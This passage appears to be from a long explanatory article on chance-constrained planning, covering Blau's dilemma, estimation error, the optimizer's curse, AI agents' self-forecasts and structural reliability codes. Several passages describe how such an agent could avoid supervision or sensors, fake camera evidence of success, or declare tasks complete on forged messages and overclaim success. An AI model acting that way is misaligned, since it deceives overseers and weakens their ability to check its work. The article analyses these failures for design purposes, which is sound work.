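Blau wrote the dilemma as 0 > EVSI > EVPI, where EVSI is the expected value of sample information (such as the warning) and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. In the middle column these values are −22.5 and −45, so perfect information does twice as much harm as the warning.

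This can't happen to someone who maximizes expected utility. Chambers and Quiggin (2001), in *Information and the Risk-Averse Firm*, credit David Blackwell with showing in 1951 that such a person never loses by having information, because they can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The company can't ignore what it learns. Once it knows that demand is 1,000, stocking 100 units has no chance of success and would violate the requirement. Similarly, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that when agents cannot settle on a single probability distribution, information can hurt them only if they have to act on it.

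Information can still be useful when the requirement applies after the company receives it. If demand were equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 units, an uninformed company would have to stock 1,000 every winter, while an informed one would stock 550 on average. Information hurts in Blau's case because the uninformed company was using its failure allowance on winters it could not identify in advance. Once it can identify them, the requirement no longer allows it to fail in them.

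### Carrying the allowance forward

The same problem appears whenever a planner replans partway through a task. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a series of plans time consistent if the original plan is still optimal when the planner reconsiders it later. Ordinary cost minimization is time consistent, but it stops being so if the planner adds a probability constraint on the final outcome and imposes it at the same level each time it replans. Carpentier and colleagues describe keeping the level fixed as a naive choice.

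They restore consistency by letting decisions depend on the whole probability distribution of the system's state, the same unwieldy object that Wang and Gros used. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, found a smaller one. The planner carries the current failure allowance along as one extra number. The allowance may rise or fall with each observation, as long as the expected change is zero:

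next allowance = current allowance + change, where E[change | what the planner knows so far] = 0

At the end, the allowance must be at least 1 if the plan failed and at least 0 if it succeeded.

The oil company starts with an allowance of 0.05. If it learns that demand is low, the allowance falls to 0 and it must succeed. If it learns that demand is high, the allowance rises to 1 and it may fail. The average allowance is (0.95 × 0) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.05, as required, and the plan costs 95.

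So the dilemma comes from imposing the requirement again after the information arrives. But to be consistent, the company must order nothing in a high-demand winter, knowing that it will fail. It can justify this only by pointing to the low-demand winters that might have happened instead, which may not convince a customer without oil.

### The dispute in *Management Science*

Blau's paper started an argument that continued in the same journal for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objected to his broader conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics, which they said he had hinted at rather than worked out.

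Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, criticized the method more generally. They compared it with recourse models, in which the planner specifies what happens after a shortage and what that costs. Following Garstka, they noted that a chance-constrained model and a recourse model can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and they argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving from one to the other.

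Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the oil company 10. If it minimizes total expected cost, it makes the same decisions as a company that has to meet its requirement after learning. Both stock 100 units when they know nothing about demand, and stock the exact amount demanded when they learn it. But the information is worth a different amount in each model.

| | Chance constraint | Recourse model |
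|---|---|---|
| Average cost without information | 100 | 100 + (0.05 × 900 × 10) = 550 |
| Average cost with exact demand | 145 | 145 |
| Value of the information | −45 | 405 |

The recourse model includes the cost of the shortages that the information prevents. In the chance-constrained model a permitted failure costs nothing, so spending 45 to prevent it looks wasteful. If shortages actually cost 10 per unit, the dilemma comes from an error in the recorded cost, and someone who used a chance-constrained model to decide whether to buy a forecast would turn down a very good one.

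Hogan and his coauthors concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and saw little evidence that people applied it carefully enough. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, answered that their critics had based a general indictment on a very simple artificial example and had analyzed it incorrectly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, said that this point was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

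A simple example is enough to show that a method can misvalue information, but not that the method is always the wrong choice. A recourse model needs a price for each shortage, and often nobody has one. The oil company, for example, started from a policy of meeting demand rather than an estimate of what an unheated house costs.

Others tried to remove the dilemma by finding a utility function behind the constraint. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, derived Bayesian values of information for both kinds of model. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, replied that introducing a utility function produces a problem that is not equivalent to the original. Information behaves well in the new problem, but that does not refute Blau's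 example. LaValle also claimed that Jagannathan's utility function had to be linear in one of its inputs. Jagannathan, in *Response*, offered a counterexample and said that the claim rested on a misstated result. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

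LaValle's main point holds regardless of who was right about linearity. No utility function that depends only on the outcome (whether the plan succeeded and what it cost) can always lead to the same choices as requiring a probability of success.

### The axiom that fails

The relevant axiom of expected utility theory here is independence. If an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The chance of getting Z is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

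A required probability of success can violate coherence even when there are only two options. Suppose a broom can fill a cauldron at a cost of 10 or skip it at no cost. If the required probability is 0.95, the broom has to fill the cauldron.

Suppose a neighbor fills the cauldron on 95% of mornings, at no cost to the broom, and the broom only has to decide what to do on the others. If it plans to fill the cauldron on those mornings, it succeeds with certainty at an expected cost of 0.5. If it plans to skip them, it succeeds with probability 0.95 at no cost. Both plans meet the requirement, so the broom picks the cheaper one and skips.

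Let the utility of a full cauldron at a cost of 10 be a, of an empty one at no cost b, and of a full one at no cost c. The first choice requires a > b. The second requires

0.05b + 0.95c > 0.05a + 0.95c

which simplifies to b > a. No utilities satisfy both. (A priced maximizer is consistent here, since it fills the cauldron in both cases if success is worth more than 10 and skips in both if it is worth less.)

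The continuity axiom, which rules out sudden jumps in preference, also fails. The broom prefers a free plan that succeeds with probability exactly 0.95 to a certain success that costs 10. If the free plan's probability of success drops by any amount, the broom switches to the plan that costs 10.

The neighbor example is also a small example of Blau's dilemma. If the broom learns that the neighbor isn't coming, and the requirement applies again, it faces the first choice instead of the second and has to spend 10. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* cites a general result by Peter Wakker that violations of independence can lead people to avoid information.

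The broom's ranking of policies still has no cycles, because among acceptable policies it always prefers the one with the lower expected cost. But the broom doesn't assign each outcome a value that stays the same from one choice to another.

### One utility function for goal and cost

Some researchers in probabilistic planning have tried to keep the priority of the goal while satisfying the axioms. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, start with someone who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. They can swim from where they are, walk upstream and swim more safely, or walk to a bridge. A planner that puts the probability of success first, as Kolobov and colleagues recommend for Everest, chooses the bridge however far away it is. Freire and Delgado prove that such a planner may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

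Their alternative gives each outcome the utility

U = u(cost) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and U = u(cost) if it does not

where u falls as cost rises but always stays between a minimum and a maximum. If K is greater than the difference between the two, every outcome that reaches the goal is better than every outcome that doesn't. The agent can still trade probability for cost, within limits. It prefers a policy with a lower probability of success P′ to one with a higher probability P only if

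P′ / P > K / (K + maximum − minimum)

With a difference of 1 and K above 89, for example, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.89 whatever their costs, even if the first costs 1,000 and the second costs 1. Freire and Delgado consider this independence from costs an advantage over a penalty for failure, which the designer has to choose again for each problem.

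This is a serious drawback for the broom. With the exponential function from their experiments, u = e^(−cost/10), and fixed costs for the plans on the cauldron menu, the broom chooses plan C when K is between about 1.1 and 9.3, D up to about 37, and E above that. Raising plan E's cost from 1,000 to a billion wouldn't change that last boundary, because u is already almost zero at 1,000 and can't go below zero. So a coherent agent of this kind can flood the workshop however much that costs, while the success-constrained broom with a requirement of 0.95 stays with C.

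The method also makes the best action depend on how much the agent has already spent, not just on its current situation. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (2019), a later paper from the same line of work, describes policies of this kind as undesirable. With the exponential function, they also have an unpleasant property: the more the agent has spent without success, the more readily it spends. If K is 2, spending 50 at the start is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of success by about 50 percentage points. After the broom has spent 50 without success, spending another 50 is worthwhile for a gain of a third of a percentage point.

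*α-MCMP*, another paper on planning with unavoidable failures, uses a relative standard, under which the chosen policy's probability of success must be at least α times that of any other policy. A designer could require this and minimize cost among the policies that meet it. At least one policy would always qualify, which an absolute requirement doesn't ensure. With α = 0.95, the broom would still choose C from the menu. But it would still fill the cauldron when alone and skip it when the neighbor usually comes, so this requirement violates independence too.

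### Does the incoherence do any harm?

An agent can have a reason to avoid information if it applies its requirement again after each observation and foresees that it will do so. The oil company would pay up to 45 to stop the demand figures from arriving. An agent in the same position might switch off a sensor or avoid a progress report, because a plan that looks acceptable now may look unacceptable after the new information arrives. If the report would have come from a person checking on its work, the agent has a reason to avoid supervision, even if nobody gave it a goal of hiding anything.

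An agent that does not look ahead has no such motive, but others can exploit it. Suppose the broom has hired a helper to fill the cauldron whenever the neighbor doesn't come. A trader offers to pay the broom 0.1 to cancel the arrangement, and it accepts because it still meets its requirement without the helper. On the 5% of mornings when the neighbor stays away, the broom no longer meets the requirement, so the trader can charge it almost 10 for a helper. The trader earns about 0.4 per morning on average. If the broom could not fill the cauldron itself, the trader could charge any amount.

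Re-imposing the requirement also brings back extreme behavior, because a broom that must again reach a 0.95 probability of success after seeing the ice can no longer give up on frozen mornings.

An agent that carries its allowance forward avoids all three problems, although it still violates independence. It never gains by avoiding free information, because the plan it would have followed without the information remains acceptable. It has only limited reason to seek information. If a blind plan already meets the requirement at a cost of 3, information can save at most 3, so the agent won't accept a higher cost to get it. A success maximizer would accept any cost for information that made success slightly more likely.

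The designer still has to specify the point from which the probability of success is calculated. Suppose Mickey comes downstairs on a frozen morning, finds the broom in the cupboard, and asks it again to fill the cauldron. If this request is part of the old task, the broom may refuse, because its plan already allowed for failing on frozen mornings. If it is a new task with its own required probability of 0.95, the broom has to spend 100.

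## What if the estimated probability of success is wrong?

The rules so far have treated the probability of success as known, but someone has to estimate it. An agent that minimizes cost looks for a plan that only just meets the requirement, which leaves little room for mistakes in the estimate. If the broom has overestimated plan C by two percentage points, the plan succeeds with probability 0.93, and the broom fails more often than Mickey allowed.

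### When demand has the wrong shape

The heating-oil company needs 132.9 units of stock if demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the mean and standard deviation are right but demand is not normally distributed, the probability that this stock meets demand may be only 0.73.

This figure comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the bound that Hillier warned was too cautious. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

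σ² / (σ² + t²)

With t = 32.9, the bound is 400 / 1,482, or 0.27. Setting the bound to the failure allowance of 0.05 gives the earlier stock of 187.2 again, which meets demand with probability at least 0.95 whatever the shape of the demand distribution. *Robust Chance Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the same step for games whose players face random constraints.

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires a success probability of at least p under every distribution the planner cannot rule out. These distributions form the ambiguity set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf about a seller who must order stock before knowing demand. The heating-oil paper appeared the same year.

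The company needs less stock when the ambiguity set is smaller. The middle row below applies if the distribution has a single peak, which Koh and colleagues assumed for their lander.

| What the company assumes | Stock for p = 0.95 | Probability of meeting demand if it is normal | Lowest probability if only the mean and standard deviation are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 132.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
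| Single peak | 156.2 | 0.9975 | 0.89 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 187.2 | 0.999993 | 0.95 |

If demand is normally distributed after all, the most cautious company has paid for 54 extra units and runs out about once in 150,000 winters.

*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) reports the criticism that only pathological distributions reach Chebyshev's bound. The distribution behind the figure of 187.2 has demand of about 95 in 95% of winters and about 187 in the rest. Demand for heating oil probably never looks like that, but a pump that works normally until a valve sticks does, so the cautious bound suits some machines better than it suits heating demand. For quantities that stay within a known range, the paper derives other bounds that use the average distance from the mean instead of the standard deviation.

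The mean and standard deviation are usually estimates too, a problem that *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) addresses. If demand is normally distributed and the company has records of twenty winters, the standard error is about 4.5 units for the mean and 3.2 for the standard deviation. To protect against these errors as well, the company needs a larger ambiguity set and more stock.

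In the broom example, this sort of caution can be dangerous. If the broom's estimates might be 3 percentage points too high, plan C could have a probability of success of only 0.92, so the broom switches to D, which has a cost of 10. If they might be 4.5 points too high, D doesn't meet the requirement either, and the broom floods the workshop. If they might be 5 points too high, no plan qualifies. Allowing for error in the probability has the same effect as raising the required probability.

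### Replacing the distribution with samples

The planner can avoid assuming a distribution by collecting examples. In the scenario approach, it draws N independent samples of whatever is uncertain and finds the lowest-cost plan that works in all of them. According to *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), the reason to sample is that chance-constrained problems are generally intractable, while the sampled version of a convex problem is also convex and can be solved with standard software.

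For the oil company, this means stocking enough to meet the highest demand recorded in N past winters. Let ε be the allowed probability of running short. The stock is too small only if every recorded demand fell below the level that demand exceeds with probability ε. The probability of this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is just under 1% for ε = 0.05 and 90 winters. So the company can be 99% confident that its stock meets demand with probability at least 0.95, whatever the shape of the distribution. If demand is normal, the stock averages about 149 units, well below 187.2.

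A plan with d adjustable numbers needs more samples. For convex problems, the guarantee is

P(true failure probability > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

The right side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The number d matters because at most d of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) calls the theorem behind this formula one of the most important results in the field, because planners can use it to calculate how many samples are enough. For Nemirovski and Shapiro's problem with 200 variables, fewer than 24,000 samples are enough, instead of 285,063.

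*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states that the guarantee assumes independent samples from the same distribution, constraints that are convex in the planner's choices, and exactly one best solution to every sampled problem. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) adds that a tie-breaking rule can satisfy the last assumption.

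The assumption about the samples is harder to satisfy. Ninety winters of records go back to a time when the houses, and perhaps the climate, were different. The samples also have to resemble the conditions in which the plan will be used, so trials in an empty workshop are little help in predicting how the broom will perform in a crowded one.

Convexity fails when the agent chooses among separate plans, like those on the cauldron menu, but a simpler argument applies. The probability that any of M unacceptable plans succeeds in all N trials is at most M(1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.05, keeping this below 1% takes 167 trials per plan for 50 plans and 360 for a million. The number of trials grows slowly with the number of plans, but the test is very strict. A plan with a true success probability of 0.98 would pass all 167 trials only about 3% of the time.

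### The cheapest plan that passes

A designer might therefore accept some failures and let through any plan that succeeds in at least 95 of 100 trials. A plan whose true probability of success is 0.90 passes this test about 5.8% of the time, which seems tolerable. But if the broom tests 50 independent plans of this kind, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Suppose the 50 plans are variations on plan B, each costing about 2.6. If the broom knew the true probabilities, it would reject them all and choose C, which costs 3. If it has only test results, it will very probably find a variation that passes and choose it because it is cheaper. The broom then saves about 0.4 but fails twice as often as the requirement allows.

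This is a form of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who ranks alternatives by estimated value and picks the best should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. If three alternatives are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 alternatives it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect weakens when the alternatives differ in true value. In a table in Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart.

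Smith and Winkler studied people who choose the highest estimate. The success-constrained agent chooses the lowest cost among the plans that pass, which makes it especially likely to pick an overestimated plan. Cheap plans tend to be less reliable, and accurate estimates would keep the unreliable ones out. When the estimates contain errors, the cheap plans that get in are mostly the lucky ones, and the agent prefers them to the sound plans because they are cheap. An agent that chose the highest success rate would rarely pick a variation on B, since the probability that any of the 50 succeeds in 99 or more trials is under 2%. (It would flood the workshop instead.)

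Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose experience shows that, of every 50 low-cost plans, one succeeds with probability 0.97 and the other 49 with probability 0.90. The good plan passes the test with probability 0.92, and on average 2.8 of the others also pass. A low-cost plan that passes therefore has about a one-in-four chance of being the good one. This calculation requires knowing how common good plans are, which may be unknown for a new kind of task.

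Testing the chosen plan again on new trials also helps, because luck in the first test does not affect the second. A variation on B passes the second test only 5.8% of the time. But if the broom tries the next cheapest plan after each failed retest, the probability that one of the 50 passes both tests is about 15%. The designer therefore has to limit the number of retests or make the test stricter.

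More trials reduce the size of the error but do not stop the agent from choosing overestimated plans. With 1,000 trials per plan and a pass mark of 950, the probability that any of the 50 passes is less than one in a million. But a plan with a true probability of 0.94 still passes about 10% of the time, so some will pass in a large enough collection of such plans. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) makes a similar point about estimated costs, where the probability of disappointment does not fall to zero as the sample grows. In the heating-oil problem, if the company stocks just enough for 95% of its recorded winters, the true probability of meeting demand is below 0.95 about 62% of the time with 100 winters and about 51% of the time with 10,000.

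A planner who wants to keep the probability of disappointment small has to add a margin. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) sets a limit on that probability and finds that the best way to respect it is to make the decision robust to every distribution close to the observed data. The planner is then using an ambiguity set again, whose size now depends on the number of samples.

A pass rate alone also does not show how precisely the probability of success is known, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Nineteen successes in 20 trials and 1,900 in 2,000 both give a rate of 95%, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate. An average over many tasks hides the differences between them. An agent that passes 95% of its tests might succeed on every task 95% of the time, or it might always succeed on most tasks and always fail on the rest.

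### Evidence the agent can change

All of this assumes that the plan does not affect the evidence. A broom that checks the water level with a camera could hold a picture of a full cauldron in front of the lens. If Mickey has defined success as the camera showing a full cauldron, this plan meets the requirement at almost no cost. If he has defined it as the cauldron being full, a broom with an accurate model of the world would predict that the trick does not help. The definition of success therefore matters as much as the estimate, and a designer who cannot see the cauldron may define success by what the camera shows.

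Minimizing cost strengthens the incentive to fake evidence, since faking it often takes less effort than doing the work. A success maximizer scored on the camera image might fill the cauldron as well as faking the image, in case the picture falls down. The success-constrained broom has no reason to fill it if the picture will stay up with probability 0.95.

An agent can also accept false evidence that it did not create. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on sites deliberately altered to cause trouble. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of those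 runs had failed.

Agents have other reasons to judge their own work generously. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticize it. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate computers, argues for an outside monitor after comparing two agents on 361 tasks. The weaker agent's claims of success were right 44.9% of the time, and it reported failure 142 times. The stronger agent never reported failure, and its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time. Since it solved about 80% of the tasks, its claims gave the user almost no help in telling whether a particular task had succeeded.

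### How well AI agents predict their own success

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked language models for a probability of success and then checked the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models for a forecast before they started command-line tasks.

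In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

| Model | Task | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% |
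| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command line | about 86% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (a small model) | Command line | about 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

Every model was overconfident, usually by much more than the 5% chance of failure that a required success probability of 0.95 allows. The tasks differ too much to rank the models from this table.

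The conjectures also involve selection, because the model chose them by its own estimates. The gap between 62% and 10% probably comes partly from the optimizer's curse and partly from general overconfidence. The study cannot separate the two, since the model made no forecasts below 50%. Two of the model's other answers worked because the questions left out conditions. In one, setting a parameter to zero made an equation impose no real condition. Both answers were mathematically correct but did not settle what the original authors had asked, so Khaitan and his coauthors did not count them.

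The estimates were still useful for ranking. About 71% of the time, a conjecture the model solved had a higher estimate than one it did not solve. Ranking helps someone decide which problem to try first, but a chance constraint compares the estimate with p, so the estimate itself has to be accurate.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the decisions were poor because those estimates were too high. A success-constrained agent that overestimates in the same way could follow its rule exactly and still choose a plan that does not meet the requirement.

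Estimates can also change for no good reason while the agent works. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on programming tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate of 27%, and the drop was similar in successful and failed attempts. An agent that rechecks its requirement as it works could switch to a more expensive plan because of such an unfounded loss of confidence.

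### Correcting an overconfident agent

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence from 39 to 26 percentage points, with similar reductions for the other two models. Asking several models may not solve the problem, because when all three forecast the outcome before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks but were right on only 13% of those.

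Training can improve the estimates more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence close to the outcome of each attempt. In a simulated household, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is the harder problem for an agent comparing plans. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a simple separate model to estimate the probability of success from the record of the whole attempt.

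The simplest correction is to fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the average gap between the two from 0.42 to 0.01, a much larger improvement than looking for bugs produced. But the original estimates barely distinguished good code from bad, so the corrected ones must lie close to 35% for nearly every task. They are accurate on average but do not help the agent find a plan that reaches 0.95.

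If an agent requires a 0.95 probability of success but overestimates its chances, it will carry out plans that fail too often. Once someone corrects its estimates, it may find that no plan meets the requirement. If its fallback is to maximize the probability of success, the correction will lead it to take extreme measures to raise that probability, regardless of cost.

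## What has structural engineering learned from designing to a target reliability?

Engineers can't test a bridge the way Mickey can test a plan, by letting the broom try it a hundred times. To be 99% confident that fewer than 7 in 100,000 structures of some type will fail, they would have to watch about 66,000 of them for their full service lives without seeing a collapse. They calculate the probability instead. Building codes have set targets for this probability for more than twenty years, so the profession's experience is useful to anyone who has to rely on an estimate they can't check.

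Engineers call their version of chance-constrained design "reliability-based design optimization". *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (Dubourg, Bourinet and Sudret, 2012) describes it as minimizing a cost while keeping the probability of failure within a set limit. The cost is usually something simple, such as weight.

### Safety in standard deviations

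A limit state is the boundary between a structure that does its job and one that doesn't, such as the load at which a column buckles. CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), the European standard on the basis of structural design, describes it with the function

g = R − E

where R is the structure's strength and E is the effect of the load. The structure survives if g is positive and fails otherwise. If g follows a normal distribution, the reliability index is its mean divided by its standard deviation:

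β = mean of g / standard deviation of g, and P(failure) = Φ(−β)

Suppose the load on a beam averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the beam's strength has a standard deviation of 15. If load and strength are independent and normally distributed, the margin g, which is strength minus load, has a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25. For a target reliability index of 3.8, strength must exceed load by an average of 3.8 × 25 = 95, so the mean strength must be 195. The probability of failure is then about 7 in 100,000.

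This is the same calculation as for the heating oil, but much further from the mean. Even there, raising the index from 3.8 to 4.3 takes only 12.5 more units of strength, about 6%, and makes failure roughly eight times less likely. An engineer can require near-certainty that a beam will hold without anyone resorting to extreme measures, because adding steel is a cheap and ordinary way to achieve it.

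The estimate is sensitive to the load's standard deviation, though. If that is really 25, the standard deviation of g is 29.2 and the index falls to 3.26, which makes failure nearly eight times as likely as the designer calculated.

### Finding the likeliest way to fail

Real structures have many uncertain quantities, and the boundary between survival and failure is usually curved. The first-order reliability method simplifies the problem as follows:

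1. Convert every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, so that the origin represents average conditions and distances are in standard deviations.
2. Find the point on the failure boundary that is closest to the origin. Engineers call it the most probable point, because it is the likeliest combination of conditions that causes failure.
3. Replace the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it there. The distance to that point is the reliability index.

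At the beam's most probable point, the load is 3.04 standard deviations above its average and the strength is 2.28 below its average. The load and strength both equal 160.8 there, so the beam is just failing. The distance is √(3.04² + 2.28²) = 3.8.

The answer is exact here because the variables are independent and normally distributed, and the boundary is flat. When the boundary is curved, a second-order method fits a curved surface at the same point, as *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) explains.

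Finding the most probable point is itself an optimization, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the design changes. The search over designs therefore has a search over ways to fail nested inside it. Each step of the inner search may require a finite-element analysis, which divides the structure into small pieces and computes the forces on each. *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019), a survey, describes the total computation as prohibitive in most cases.

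The performance-measure approach makes the inner search easier. It fixes the distance from the origin at the target index and looks for the worst conditions at that distance. If the beam's mean strength is 180, the ordinary method finds an index of 3.2, which is below the target of 3.8. The performance-measure approach finds that under the worst conditions 3.8 standard deviations away, the strength falls short of the load by 15. In this simple case, adding exactly 15 to the mean strength meets the target. Lopez and Beck, in *Reliability-based design optimization strategies based on FORM*, explain that minimizing a complicated function under a simple constraint is easier than minimizing a simple function under a complicated constraint.

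Sequential methods separate the optimization loop from the reliability analysis. The designer optimizes the structure as if nothing were uncertain, finds the worst conditions for that design, shifts the constraint to allow for them, and optimizes again. Each round needs only one reliability analysis. Suppose the standard deviation of the beam's strength is 10% of its mean, so that a stronger beam also varies more. The first round gives a mean strength of 100, just enough for the average load. The next rounds give 185, 203.5 and 208.4, before the answer settles at about 210.3.

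Lopez and Beck tested several methods on a steel plate with a quarter-circle cut out of one corner. They sought to minimize the plate's volume while keeping the stress below the level at which steel deforms permanently. For a target reliability index of 4, with thickness and radius following lognormal distributions, the nested method took 816 finite-element runs and about 3 hours 20 minutes. The fastest method, which updates an approximate index instead of recalculating it, took 96 runs and 27 minutes. Lopez and Beck add that the best method probably depends on the problem.

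### A submarine hull

Dubourg and colleagues optimized a section of submarine hull, a steel cylinder stiffened by a T-shaped ring inside. They chose five dimensions to minimize the weight of the steel relative to the weight of the water the section displaces. The target reliability index at a depth of 250 meters was 6, or a failure probability of about one in a billion.

They compared this with a conventional worst-case design, which assumes a depth of 340 meters and the largest permitted flaws in the hull's shape. They also used two models of the hull's strength, a detailed finite-element model and simplified formulas from design practice.

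| Method | Strength model | Weight of steel relative to water | Index at 250 m | Thickness of the ring's web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Finite-element | 19.6% | 4.99 | 19.5 mm |
| Worst case | Simplified | 20.0% | 3.81 | 8.1 mm |
| Target index of 6 | Finite-element | 23.6% | 6.06 | 14.4 mm |
| Target index of 6 | Simplified | 28.5% | 6.11 | 12.1 mm |

The hulls designed to a target reliability index are heavier because the target is stricter, not because designing to a probability is wasteful. At that target, using the detailed model instead of the simplified formulas saves 17% of the weight, because the formulas include safety margins of unknown size. A designer who uses the worst-case method doesn't know what index the hull will have. The two hulls designed that way had indices of 4.99 and 3.81, although each figure depends on the strength model used.

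The last column is the most relevant to agents. The web, the upright part of the T, can buckle sideways, a failure called frame tripping. The simplified formulas leave this failure out. The designers knew this, so they added a slenderness limit from a British standard. The worst-case optimizer thinned the web until it reached that limit. Without the limit, a still thinner web would probably have been cheaper and would have passed every calculation.

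### How codes choose the target

CEN sorts structures by the consequences of failure and recommends a minimum index for each class. It also recommends who should check the design.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Index over 50 years | Failures per 100,000 | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, barns people rarely enter | 3.3 | 48 | The designer |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 | Someone else in the organization |
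| High | Grandstands, large concert halls | 4.3 | 0.9 | A separate organization |

Failures that don't threaten collapse have a much looser target. For structures in the middle class, the 50-year index for irreversible problems with normal use is 1.5, which permits about a 7% chance of such a problem over that period. A separate allowance like this for each kind of failure would have kept the broom from abandoning the frozen mornings.

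These targets apply to individual members, such as a beam or a column. If a building has 100 members and each just meets the 3.8 target, Boole's inequality guarantees only that the probability of any member failing is at most about 0.7%. (One failed member need not bring the building down.)

Most engineers use these targets indirectly, through fixed safety factors. CEN's standard simplification sets the load 0.7 × β standard deviations above its mean and the strength 0.8 × β standard deviations below its mean, and requires the strength to be at least as large as the load. For the beam, the load becomes 153.2 and the strength becomes its mean minus 45.6, so the mean strength must be at least 198.8. This is 3.8 units more than the exact calculation requires, but the engineer doesn't have to do any probability theory.

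CEN explains that most of its factors came from a long tradition of building rather than from statistics. The committees chose factors that would give about the same level of safety as existing structures, most of which had stayed up, so the target probability partly described what builders already did.

According to BSI (2026), the British standards body, an amended text of this European code supersedes its 2023 edition, which BSI will withdraw on 30 March 2028.

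### Where economics comes in

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety also considers how much safety costs. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, part of its model code, gives these indices for a period of one year:

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

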